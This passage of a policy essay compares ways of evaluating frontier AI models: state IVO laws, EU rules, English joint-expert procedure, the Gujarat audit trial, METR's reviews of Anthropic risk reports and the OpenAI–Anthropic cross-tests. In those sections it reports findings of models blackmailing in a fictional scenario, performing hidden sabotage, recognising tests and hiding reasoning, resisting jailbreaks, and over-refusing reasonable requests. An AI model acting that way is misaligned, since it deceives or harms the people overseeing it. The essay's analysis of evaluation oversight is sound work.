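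California took the opposite approach. Its Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods, so a weak or captive evaluator should have trouble qualifying. But developers do not have to hire one, so a company that expected a bad result could go without, and the public would learn nothing about its model. Registration under AB 1405 will make it easier to see who is auditing AI systems, but registration alone does not show that those auditors are competent.

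Connecticut's small pilot gives more of the powers to the state, which selects the IVOs and sets the risk standards they apply. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study whether IVOs are feasible, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

The FRONTIER AI Act would make assessment compulsory, as in Illinois, and have the government license evaluators. It was still a bill when Kalkar and colleagues published their survey. A separate draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give most of the licensing to CAISI, which now tests models by agreement and would then decide who else may test them.

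Licensing does not settle who decides what gets evaluated. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers should define which systems need verification and that IVOs should not decide which risks warrant regulation. They also want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the IVO examined. More broadly, they say the current measures concentrate on catastrophic risks from a few large models and neglect the ordinary harms of AI in hiring and other everyday decisions.

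In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, signatories commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models. The developer appoints the evaluators. Exceptions include cases where a developer searches early and still finds nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

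Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts independent of AI providers to do so, if the developer has supplied insufficient information or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to fine these developers. Almost everywhere else, developers choose the evaluators and control their access to the model.

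### Whether anyone is jointly instructed

None of these arrangements uses a jointly instructed evaluator in the full sense. No regulator is party to the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI. An Article 92 expert would work for the Commission alone. Illinois requires the audit but does not instruct the auditor. Connecticut chooses the evaluators and writes the standards without needing the developer's agreement.

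Of the arrangements already in use, the EU Code comes closest to joint instruction. The developer picks the evaluator and settles the details, but the Code sets out how to test, and independent experts drafted it in a process the Commission organised. Developers that sign the Code must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model, including any available reports from outside evaluators. Both sides therefore influence the evaluator's task and can see its findings. But the AI Office does not approve the appointment or instruct the evaluator on a particular model, so it could not insist that M's evaluator try a stronger attack before M went on sale.

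METR works with both AI companies and governments, but under separate engagements. It assesses Anthropic and OpenAI, has a partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Charnock and colleagues would bring a government into embedded assessment only for particularly serious or unresolved concerns, after the company's own oversight had failed. For METR's work at Anthropic to be jointly instructed, a regulator would have to join the agreement from the start, have a say in the scope and have the right to read the evidence that Anthropic removes from the public version.

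## One evaluator instructed jointly by developer and regulator

AI has no jointly instructed evaluators yet, but English civil courts have long used single joint experts, each of whom prepares a report for the court on behalf of two or more of the parties to a dispute. In cases about injuries, engines and company shares, judges have had to settle who picks the expert, who pays, and what a party can do when it thinks the expert is wrong. A regulator would face the same questions with M.

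### Why English courts turned to joint experts

Until the late 1990s, each side in an English civil case usually hired its own expert. Lord Woolf, the senior judge who led an inquiry into the civil courts, thought this made cases slow, expensive and complicated. According to *Expert Evidence* (Woolf, 1996), some experts argued for whoever had hired them. Lawyers pressed experts to "improve" their reports, and when a court ordered opposing experts to meet, lawyers sometimes told them not to agree.

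Woolf proposed that the parties jointly appoint one expert. Michael Lee (1997), of the law firm Norton Rose, listed the benefits Woolf expected: a better chance of impartiality, savings of time and money, more settlements out of court, and a more equal footing between the parties. Woolf would normally have let the parties choose the expert, with a professional body choosing if they could not agree.

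Many of the people Woolf consulted objected that the parties would hire their own experts anyway, so a neutral one would save nothing, and that judges ought to hear the legitimate differences of opinion within a field. In medical negligence cases, some would accept a joint expert on how much compensation a patient should receive, but not on whether the doctor was at fault. According to Formby's *Single joint experts*, Woolf's final report acknowledged how strong the opposition was.

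In a thesis on party-appointed experts in three legal systems, Deller (2024) argues that no reliable data show the problems were acute in the late 1990s and early 2000s. If that is right, the reform rested more on judges' complaints than on measurements of how often hired experts slanted their evidence.

### Choosing, instructing and paying the expert

Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, *Experts and Assessors*, governs expert evidence in the civil courts. Under rule 35.7, when two or more parties want expert evidence on the same issue, the court may direct that a single joint expert give it. If the parties can't agree on an expert, the court may choose one from a list that they have prepared or identified, or order another selection method. A party therefore can't prevent the appointment by rejecting every candidate.

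Under Rule 35.8, *Instructions to a single joint expert*, each party may instruct the expert but must send a copy of its instructions to the other parties at the same time. The court may give directions about the expert's fee and about any inspection, examination or experiment the expert wants to carry out. Before anyone instructs the expert, the court may also cap the fee and order the parties to pay that amount into court.

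Unless the court orders otherwise, the parties are jointly and severally liable for the expert's fee, so the expert can recover all of it from any one of them. If a joint expert charges £10,000 and one party refuses to pay its half because it is unhappy with the report, the expert can collect the full £10,000 from the other party, which must then pursue the first for its share. This makes it hard for a party to punish an expert by withholding payment.

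Other rules in Part 35 support the expert's independence. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. The report must state the substance of all material instructions, including spoken ones. Parties may put written questions to the expert once, within 28 days of receiving the report and normally only to clarify it. The answers become part of the report. The expert can ask the court for directions, for instance when two sets of instructions conflict.

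### When a party rejects the joint report

The leading case is *Daniels v Walker*, which the Court of Appeal decided in May 2000. A driver had severely injured a seven-year-old boy and admitted liability. The Law Gazette reported that the remaining dispute was whether the boy needed full-time or part-time care. The parties agreed to instruct one occupational therapist, but the defendant was unhappy with her recommendations and asked for a second expert. Litigation Letter's *Instructing Second Expert* reports that the trial judge refused and suggested written questions instead.

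The Court of Appeal overruled him. Lord Woolf, who gave the main judgment, held that a party that agrees to a joint expert does not give up the chance to consult another. In a substantial case the joint report is "the first step in obtaining expert evidence", and he hoped it would usually be the last. A party that wants more information for reasons that are "not fanciful" should normally be able to get it, subject to the court's discretion. The defendant had also objected to the claimant's instructions to the therapist. Woolf held that parties should agree on joint instructions if possible, but that either may send its own if they cannot agree, as isurv's *Daniels v Walker* explains.

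Woolf also said that the dissatisfied party should usually begin by putting questions to the joint expert. If the answers don't settle the matter, it can obtain its own report, and the two experts then meet to try to agree. The judge should wait until after that meeting to decide what further evidence to hear. Oral evidence should be a last resort because of its cost. Where a modest sum is at stake, the court may allow only the questions.

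Later judges have allowed second experts more readily on some issues than on others. *‘For Reasons Which Are Not Fanciful’*, a survey of the case law in the Financial Remedies Journal, describes *Bulic v Harwoods*, a 2012 dispute over a car engine failure. The claimant blamed poor servicing and an inherent defect, and the defendants blamed an unknown person for overfilling the oil. A week before the trial, the claimant lost confidence in the joint expert. On appeal, Mr Justice Eady allowed him his own expert, reasoning that saving time and money matters less the more central the issue is. He added that comparing two experts is likely to teach a court more when the question is technical than when it is a matter of general impression. A dispute about whether M can take over a company network would be both central and technical.

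In the 2020 case *Hinson v Hare Realizations*, by contrast, the High Court upheld the refusal to let the claimant replace the joint expert, although the expert's evidence was again central and technical. The claimant had chosen the expert, questioned the expert twice and applied late for a replacement.

A more recent case shows what can go wrong when a court stops at the joint report. John Seneschall, a minority shareholder in a start-up called Trisant Foods, had won a claim that the majority had unfairly excluded him from the business, and the court needed to value his shares. The joint expert applied four valuation methods, all of which valued the shares at zero. Seneschall could not reconcile this with the £1.8 million that the majority shareholder had agreed to invest in the same company. His lawyers sent the joint expert 19 questions, thought he had answered only 11, and consulted a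 valuer who favoured methods designed for start-ups. That valuer estimated that the whole company was worth £2.55 million based on the price the investor had paid, or £1.14 million to £1.3 million by another method.

The trial judge refused to admit the second valuation and accepted the figure of nil. In *John Seneschall v Trisant Foods Limited & Ors*, Johnson (2024) held on appeal that the two experts should have met before the trial judge decided. He also found it unjust that the trial judge had rejected the start-up methods without hearing from an expert who supported them. Nobody opposed the appeal, and Johnson did not decide which valuation was right.

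### Why fewer experts took joint work

Joint experts became more common around 2000, after Woolf's reforms, but later became less common. In a 2013 survey by the UK Register of Expert Witnesses, 57% of experts had acted as joint experts, down from 73% in 2011. They received eight joint instructions a year on average, less than half the 2009 figure, according to New Law Journal's *Demise of the single joint expert?* (2013).

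The Register's editor, Chris Pamplin, pointed to the end of expert witnesses' immunity in 2011, which let clients sue experts over their evidence. A joint expert has at least two clients, and a report that pleases one will often displease another. Pamplin had heard from experts who used to support joint instruction but now refused it.

The survey is weak evidence of how large the decline was. Experts who have acted jointly once always count as having done so, so the share who have ever done it should fall slowly. The drop of 16 points in two years may therefore partly reflect a change in who answered. The fall in yearly instructions is harder to explain that way. Neither figure shows whether joint reports were accurate.

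An AI evaluator would probably fear being sued more. If a small non-profit found that M was above the threshold, the developer might lose a product launch worth far more than the non-profit could pay in damages. Evaluators might then refuse joint work, or write findings too vague to sue over. A law could protect them from claims over findings made in good faith, while leaving them liable for dishonesty or gross carelessness.

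### The procedure applied to M

No law provides for the procedure described here. It is constructed by applying rules 35.7 and 35.8, and the steps from *Daniels v Walker*, to M's developer and a regulator.

The process begins with a direction that one evaluator examine the claim that M is below the cyber-capability threshold. The developer and the regulator exchange lists of acceptable evaluators and appoint one that appears on both. If the lists have no name in common, an English court would choose. The regulator can't fairly do this because it is one of the two parties instructing the evaluator, so a tribunal or professional body would have to choose, or the parties could draw lots.

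Each side then writes its instructions and sends the other a copy. The developer asks for tests of the version it will sell, with safeguards on. The regulator asks for tests of a version without refusal training, with the token limit raised until M stops improving. The evaluator can do both, and its report lists what each side asked for, so readers can see whether either tried to steer the result.

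Suppose that the tribunal caps the evaluator's fee at £500,000 and the parties deposit the money before testing begins. The developer can then no longer delay the last payment until it has seen a draft. But a cap affects an AI evaluation more than a survey, where it only limits the surveyor's hours. Elicitation depends on the tokens and days that the fee pays for, so a low cap makes the evaluator more likely to miss a capability. Both parties might welcome a low cap because they share the bill.

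The English model fits worst on access to evidence. When one party holds information that the other can't reasonably get, rule 35.9 lets the court order the first party to write it down and hand over a copy. This works for a set of accounts, but M's evaluator needs the model itself, in several versions, and enough computing power to run it. The court's power under rule 35.8 to give directions about experiments comes closer, but it depends on the expert already having access to the thing to be examined. Joint instruction would need a law that compels access, as Article 92 of the EU AI Act does for the Commission's own experts.

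Contact with the developer during testing causes a further problem. In *Peet v Mid-Kent Healthcare NHS Trust* (2001), which Law Gazette's *Personal injury law* covers, the Court of Appeal held that one party may not meet a joint expert alone without the other's consent, a rule meant to stop private persuasion. But M's evaluator needs frequent help from the developer's engineers, who over several weeks might also persuade it that a successful attack was a fluke or that a particular harness was unrealistic. The parties could keep a shared record of all technical conversations and let the regulator's staff join any of them, though the regulator would need staff who could follow the discussion.

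The evaluator sends its report and the evidence to both sides on the same day. The regulator asks, in writing, whether M's performance was still improving when the money ran out, and the answer becomes part of the report. The regulator can't use a clarifying question to demand a new round of attacks. If the answer is worrying, the regulator takes the next step in *Daniels v Walker* and commissions a second evaluator, who meets the first to narrow their differences. A developer waiting to launch M would want these steps to take days, so the deadline for questions would have to be shorter than the 28 days parties have in court.

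Finally, the arrangement again differs from a court case because the regulator both instructs the evaluator and makes the decision. A judge doesn't instruct the expert as a party and has no stake in the result, but the regulator may have one. It could word its instructions to support a decision it already favours, whether strict or lenient. To reduce this risk, one office of the regulator could instruct the evaluator while another decided, with an appeal to an independent tribunal. The evaluator's overriding duty would also need to be defined differently. A court expert owes that duty to the court, but if the evaluator owed it to the regulator, the developer could reasonably complain that the evaluator answered to the opposing party. A law could instead require the evaluator to give its honest opinion whoever benefits.

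### The argument for joint instruction

The case for joint instruction rests on four premises:

1. A joint evaluator has no single side to please, so its judgement won't drift towards one.
2. The developer and the regulator see the same instructions and evidence, so neither gains from information that the other lacks.
3. One evaluation costs less than two.
4. One report gives the regulator a clear finding to act on.

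Each of the four conditions holds in part. If all of them held fully, a joint evaluation would give the regulator a more trustworthy basis for its decision than separate evaluations by each side, and would cost less.

Joint instruction would stop the developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator, because the regulator could reject its choice. But an evaluator with two clients depends on both for future work. Few companies build the most capable models, and a country may have only one regulator, so an evaluator that angered either could lose much of its income. Similarly, Building, a construction trade magazine, notes that some experts gain a reputation, deserved or not, for favouring one side, and that employers might avoid a claims consultant they regard as a contractors' man. An evaluator that wants work from both the developer and the regulator has a reason to avoid findings that would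 make it unacceptable to either. This may lead it to report a moderate finding, which would be wrong if M can take over a network.

The premise also depends on the two clients wanting different things. In an injury claim they do, because the claimant's gain is the defendant's loss. A regulator may be less opposed to the developer, because it relies on the developer's goodwill for access or fears criticism for delaying a successful domestic company. Both clients would then prefer to hear that M is safe to sell, and an evaluator could please them both by missing the danger, while the people most at risk, such as the hospital's patients, have no say in the evaluator's instructions.

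The main benefit of joint instruction is that both parties see the same evidence. A regulator that had helped instruct METR, for example, could have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's public reports. But the regulator also needs the expertise to judge that evidence. In 1996, Woolf noticed the same imbalance in expertise between hospitals and patients. A hospital can consult its own doctors, while a patient may have to pay for an investigation just to learn whether there is a case. His inquiry asked whether courts should be able to order defendants to provide their in-house experts' views.

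For M, the regulator could require the developer to disclose its own best results on the evaluator's tasks, with the prompts and harness that produced them. If the developer's engineers got better results than the evaluator, the evaluator's elicitation was too weak. The regulator would also want its own technical adviser. According to Lee, Woolf's proposals allowed each party an adviser who could assist the joint expert but would not be a witness.

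How much joint instruction saves depends on how often the parties accept the report. Suppose every evaluation costs one unit. Two opposing evaluators cost two units. A joint evaluator costs one, but if both sides reject the report and each hires its own evaluator, the total rises to three. This happened in the 2019 divorce case *FW v FH*, in which both spouses rejected a joint valuation and each obtained permission for another valuer. If the chance of a double rejection is q, and the parties otherwise accept the report, the expected cost is 1 + 2q, so joint instruction is cheaper only when q is below one half. If just one side hires a second evaluator, the total is two units, the same as for two opposing evaluators.

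A team that isn't needed for M can test another model, a benefit this calculation leaves out. In a 2005 case about medical evidence in the family courts, Lord Justice Wall called experts there "a precious and scarce resource". Teams able to test the most capable AI models are also precious and scarce. But Wall also observed that a second opinion need not prolong a case, because when it confirms the first, the dispute often shrinks or disappears.

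A regulator can act more easily on one report than on two that disagree, but a single clear report can hide an error that a disagreement would have exposed. In the Trisant Foods case, four methods gave the same value, which looked like strong confirmation. However, the same person had chosen all four, and none was among the methods the other valuer considered usual for a start-up. An evaluator who ran hundreds of attacks on M with one unsuitable harness would likewise produce a clear but incorrect report.

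Under joint instruction, nobody is paid to look for such blind spots, as an evaluator hired by the other side would be. The developer and regulator could ask the evaluator to challenge its own methods, but if it had thought of a better harness, it would presumably have used it already.

*Daniels v Walker* offers a partial remedy, since either client may ask for a second evaluator. In M's case, this would correct false alarms better than misses. If the joint evaluator wrongly reports that M is above the threshold, the developer has the money to challenge the finding and engineers who can locate the mistake. The developer has no reason to challenge a mistaken report that M is below the threshold, and the regulator may not know the report is wrong. Seneschall had a clue, because someone had recently paid for the supposedly worthless shares. A regulator would need similar clues, such as strong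 results from comparable models or a score far below the recent trend, and permission to order a second evaluation on that basis.

Compromise over the instructions can also create blind spots. If the regulator wants M tested with up to 100 million tokens per attempt and the developer proposes 10 million, they might settle on 40 million, a figure that has no connection with how many tokens an attacker would use. The parties might also drop a disputed task to keep to the timetable, and the final report would then omit the question on which they disagreed. Separate instructions, which *Daniels v Walker* permits, reduce this problem only if the fee covers both sets of work.

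A single jointly instructed evaluator can therefore save money without much risk on routine questions about M, such as how often its safeguards refuse a standard set of requests. For questions about the limit of what M can do, the reasoning in *Bulic* favours a second evaluator.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Courts rarely learn the right answer, so English case law can't show whether joint experts are more accurate than other experts. An experiment with pollution auditors in India gives better evidence on how appointment and payment affect honesty, because the researchers could remeasure the pollution themselves.

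In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors measured pollution from industrial plants and reported the results for use by the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system over two years with the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. They studied 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that took part.

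The new system made several changes at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so their pay did not depend on pleasing the plant. Independent technical teams then repeated some of the auditors' measurements, called back-checks, using the same technology and standard procedures. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings. Back-checks in the comparison group showed how inaccurate the auditors' readings were there.

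Auditors in the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For particulates (airborne dust), they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. In AI evaluation terms, these errors were misses, and they favoured the client who paid.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Pollution at plants in the new system also fell modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, presumably because owners expected the regulator to learn the truth. 3ie, a body that promotes impact evaluation, called this the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation and reported that the Gujarat regulator was changing its rules to make auditors independent.

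The experiment is strong evidence that auditors chosen and paid by a company can skew their findings in its favour, and that a different arrangement can largely prevent this. It isn't direct evidence for joint instruction, which shares only some features of the system that worked.

| Feature | New system in Gujarat | Joint instruction on the English model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor or expert | Random assignment | The parties agree; otherwise the court chooses, by any method it likes |
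| Source of the fee | Central pool | The parties, who are each liable for all of it |
| Size of the fee | Fixed in advance | The court may cap it and collect it in advance |
| Independent repeat measurements | Yes, on a sample of readings | None by routine; a second expert only if a party asks |
| Reward for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | None |

Joint instruction addresses the most obvious fault in the old system, because the company no longer chooses the evaluator alone. A fee paid into court resembles a central pool, but the money still comes from the two clients, and the evaluator still needs them to agree to its next appointment. The largest difference is that joint instruction has no back-checks. Because the experiment introduced the changes as a package, the main results don't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved without back-checks.

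A regulator could add the missing features to joint instruction. The developer and the regulator could approve a list of qualified evaluators, and a lottery could then pick one for each model. Rule 35.7 would allow a court to order such a lottery. A levy on all developers could pay the evaluators. The regulator could also commission repeat tests for a random sample of finished evaluations, without waiting for a complaint.

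Back-checking an evaluation of M would be harder than back-checking a chimney reading. The Indian teams could repeat a reading with the same instrument because the instrument worked and the fault lay in what auditors wrote down. An honest evaluator with a poor harness can miss what M can do, and a second team using the same harness would miss it too. To catch this error, the second team would need the freedom to choose its own harness and a reason to look for a better one.

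## Evaluations contested by opposing evaluators

The main attraction of contested evaluation is that an evaluator working for the opposing side has both the freedom and a reason to attack M hard. Lord Woolf objected to experts who argued for whoever had hired them, but defenders of contested evidence expect this behaviour and try to use it. If the developer's evaluator attacks M half-heartedly, an opponent who wants to prove that M is dangerous should find the attack the first evaluator missed.

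### Four ways to contest a finding about M

In the form most familiar from the courts, each side appoints and pays its own evaluator. For example, M's developer hires one, who reports that M failed in all twenty attacks on the practice network. The regulator hires another, who uses a different harness and reports two successes in twenty. Each evaluator criticises the other's work, and the regulator decides whom to believe.

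Appointing a challenger costs less than a second full evaluation. One evaluator tests M and writes a report, and the regulator pays someone else to look for faults in it. The challenger may not need to run M, because some faults can be found in the report, such as a low token limit or broken runs counted as failures. But a challenger who never runs M can show only that the report leaves the question open, and can't settle it by producing a successful attack.

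In cross-testing, a rival AI company tests M. The rival has engineers and computing power that few other outsiders can match, but it would gain if M's launch were delayed. It would also learn a lot about a competitor's product. If M's developer will in turn test the rival's next model, both companies have a reason to be lenient.

Opposing evaluators can also work partly together. They can agree before testing on the practice network, the number of attempts and what counts as a success, and each can state what result would change its mind. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration. Alternatively, they can test M separately, write down where they agree and disagree, and answer the regulator's questions side by side.

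AI companies have already tried cross-testing and something close to an appointed challenger.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports since 2025, mostly by examining Anthropic's argument and asking for the evidence behind it, as an appointed challenger would.

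An early report covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harm that a model causes by pursuing its own aims. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR (2025) replied that Anthropic had not said exactly which tasks it meant, and that the claim did not hold for simple reasoning, such as noticing a test. METR also thought that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. It considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low, though with slightly less confidence. Anthropic supplied more evidence during the review, and both organisations revised their documents several times.

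METR (2026) disputed the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests for Claude Opus 4.6, because the model might have recognised them as tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR (2026) recorded in the full review that Anthropic had shared the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but part of its confidence came from evidence outside Anthropic's report: the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

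The clearest dispute concerned Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed little risk through automated research. Besides the faults in the design of the staff survey, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model.

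METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it. A regulator needs to know both, because a developer may reuse a weak argument for its next, more capable model. METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It advised people to read the original. A challenger who published only a review of the corrected report would leave no record of the mistake.

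Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. This layout makes it easier for a challenger to dispute one claim and show which other conclusions depend on it. Anthropic also lists limitations, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes, a concern METR had raised in March.

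Challengers had different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their METR review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it asked for no redactions. METR's review of the section on automated research in the same report drew on much more information, including private data that Anthropic had shared over 11 weeks.

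That second review produced a dispute over the size of the speed-up from AI. The public report acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the internal version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

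METR's staff interpreted the evidence differently. In the official review, METR called it only plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But in a comment quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. METR also listed weaknesses in its own estimate, including that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR had to raise these weaknesses itself because there was no opposing evaluator to press them.

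In all four reviews whose conclusions appear here, METR agreed that the risk was low. The models may have posed little risk, but METR was also not a full opponent, because nobody paid it to defeat Anthropic's case and no regulator was waiting to rule on the dispute. METR wrote that it had not designed its wider pilot, which covered four companies in early 2026, to provide robust accountability.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

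In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Each company used the other's API, the service that lets outside software send requests to a model, and each relaxed some safety filters so that the tests could run. The companies were mainly interested in propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity.

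*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. A version of Claude played the user in long simulated conversations and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Another instance of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had taken part. The main scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

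OpenAI (2025) ran its tests on the two Claude models and compared the results with those of its own four.

| Behaviour | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a user do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude Opus 4; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were similarly cautious |
| Refusing reasonable requests | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4% of extreme scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
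| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified set-up |
| Protecting a password | OpenAI | Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly |
| Resisting jailbreaks (tricks to get round safety training) | OpenAI | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering questions that invite invention | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more |

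Both companies reported some favorable results about their competitor's models. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better. OpenAI reported that Claude performed best of any model on conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. But each company chose which of its tests to run, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. Both warned against precise comparisons. The exercise therefore shows that rivals can report fairly on each other when they have agreed to cooperate, but it is weaker evidence about rivals whose findings could stop a launch.

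The larger problem was that Anthropic was unfamiliar with running OpenAI's models. It used a harness built for Claude, which wrote tool requests into the text of the conversation instead of sending them through OpenAI's own system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations, often ending their turn before making the request. In a separate test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, which made OpenAI's models look less dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to differences in effective capability under their harness, which discarded private reasoning between turns, as ARC Prize's official harness later did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a rival strongly motivated to prove M dangerous could miss an attack because it didn't know how to run M well.

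OpenAI's tests had a similar problem. For its test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had written to probe OpenAI's own models, so the test might have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes. Once OpenAI allowed for them, Claude performed about as well as o3 in one jailbreak scenario.

Bowman and colleagues expected exercises like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and need expertise in unfamiliar models. They preferred to release test materials for anyone to use. That would let many outsiders test M, but also let M's developer train on the tests.

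### What would make contest work

The argument for contested evaluation needs four things to be true in M's case:

1. Each side gains by exposing the other's errors.
2. Both sides can reach the evidence.
3. Inventing support for a claim costs more than finding it.
4. The regulator can tell a good rebuttal from a bad one.

If all four were true, an opponent would have the motive and means to refute any false claim about M, and the regulator would be able to recognise the refutation. Any remaining errors would be ones that neither side could find.

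### Motive, allegiance and money

As with a joint report, M's developer will readily expose a false alarm, but few others have a reason to expose a miss. A rival company would gain if the regulator delayed M, but pushing for a strict test would risk equally strict tests of its own models. The regulator can create the missing incentive by hiring an evaluator to find a working attack and paying a bonus if others can reproduce it.

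The same motive can distort the opponent's judgement. When an expert's judgement drifts towards the side that hired them, this is called the allegiance effect. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, deceiving some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two well-researched risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with effect sizes of up to 0.85.

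An effect size of 0.85 means that the two groups' average scores were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If both groups' scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. That was the largest gap, and the researchers found the effect only among some experts. But the researchers decided which side each expert believed had hired them, so lawyers picking sympathetic experts cannot explain the gap.

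The experiment concerned forensic experts, but AI evaluators also make judgements that could drift in a client's favour, even when the evaluators are honest. They decide when to stop trying new prompts, whether a hint invalidates a run and how to score cheating. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much the scoring of cheating can matter.

Opposing evaluators' biases cancel out only if they are equally large and the regulator takes the midpoint of the two scores. Murrie's experiment can't show whether the biases were equal, because it compared the two groups with each other and not with a known correct score.

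In real disputes, selection adds to the effect of allegiance, because a lawyer who needs a particular opinion can look for an expert who already holds it. *Expert Asymmetry* (Granato, Callister and Pang, 2026) uses hand-collected data on ten years of American securities class actions, in which investors sue a company together. Almost all the experts worked only for investors or only for defendants. If M's developer hired an evaluator known for mild findings and the regulator hired one known for alarming findings, the gap between their reports would partly reflect those choices.

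The two sides may also spend very different amounts. Granato and colleagues found that defence experts had more prestigious credentials than investors' experts and cost at least 36% more per hour. They attribute the gap to the fact that investors' lawyers pay for experts up front and receive only a share of any award. Suppose an extra $100,000 spent on experts would move the expected award by $200,000. The defendant would save $200,000, but an investors' lawyer on a 30% share would gain only $60,000, so the spending makes financial sense only for the defendant.

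A regulator faces a similar imbalance. It pays for an opposing evaluator out of a fixed budget, while the benefits of stopping a dangerous model go to the public. The developer pays for its own evaluator and keeps the profits from the launch. Granato and colleagues measured experts' price and prestige, and a higher fee does not prove that an expert is more accurate. But in AI evaluation, money also buys tokens and testing time, which directly affect what an evaluator can find. Granato and colleagues see the imbalance as a reason for courts to appoint more experts of their own.

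### Reaching the evidence

Opposing experts in court usually work from the same documents, but an opposing evaluator of M can challenge only what the developer lets it see. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic's researchers could not use tests that depended on OpenAI's private reasoning text, and they left out o3-pro because their tools did not support it well.

Redaction also makes it hard to contest METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to put it together. A second reading by someone with different assumptions is most useful for this kind of evidence. Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, according to ETV Bharat. Although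 METR and Anthropic mostly agree, their agreement does not replace scrutiny by an opponent who has seen the same evidence.

Courts handle trade secrets by letting named experts see documents under confidentiality orders. A regulator could do the same for M, giving the opposing evaluator the versions of the model, harness and logs that the developer's evaluator has. If the opposing evaluator has less access, the developer's evaluator can answer any criticism by saying that the critic has not seen the full record.

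### The cost of inventing evidence

*Dueling Experts, Evidence Production, and Imperfect Verification* describes a mathematical model of two partisan experts and a judge. Evidence is good if it gives the judge information about the truth and bad if it doesn't. Each expert presents good evidence if it supports that expert's side, and otherwise fabricates bad evidence. The judge sometimes mistakes one kind of evidence for the other.

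In equilibrium, when neither expert can do better by changing strategy, the two always contradict each other, but one of them always gives the judge whatever good evidence is available. A regulator who hears two evaluators disagree about M should therefore not conclude that nobody knows the answer, because one of them may have the decisive result.

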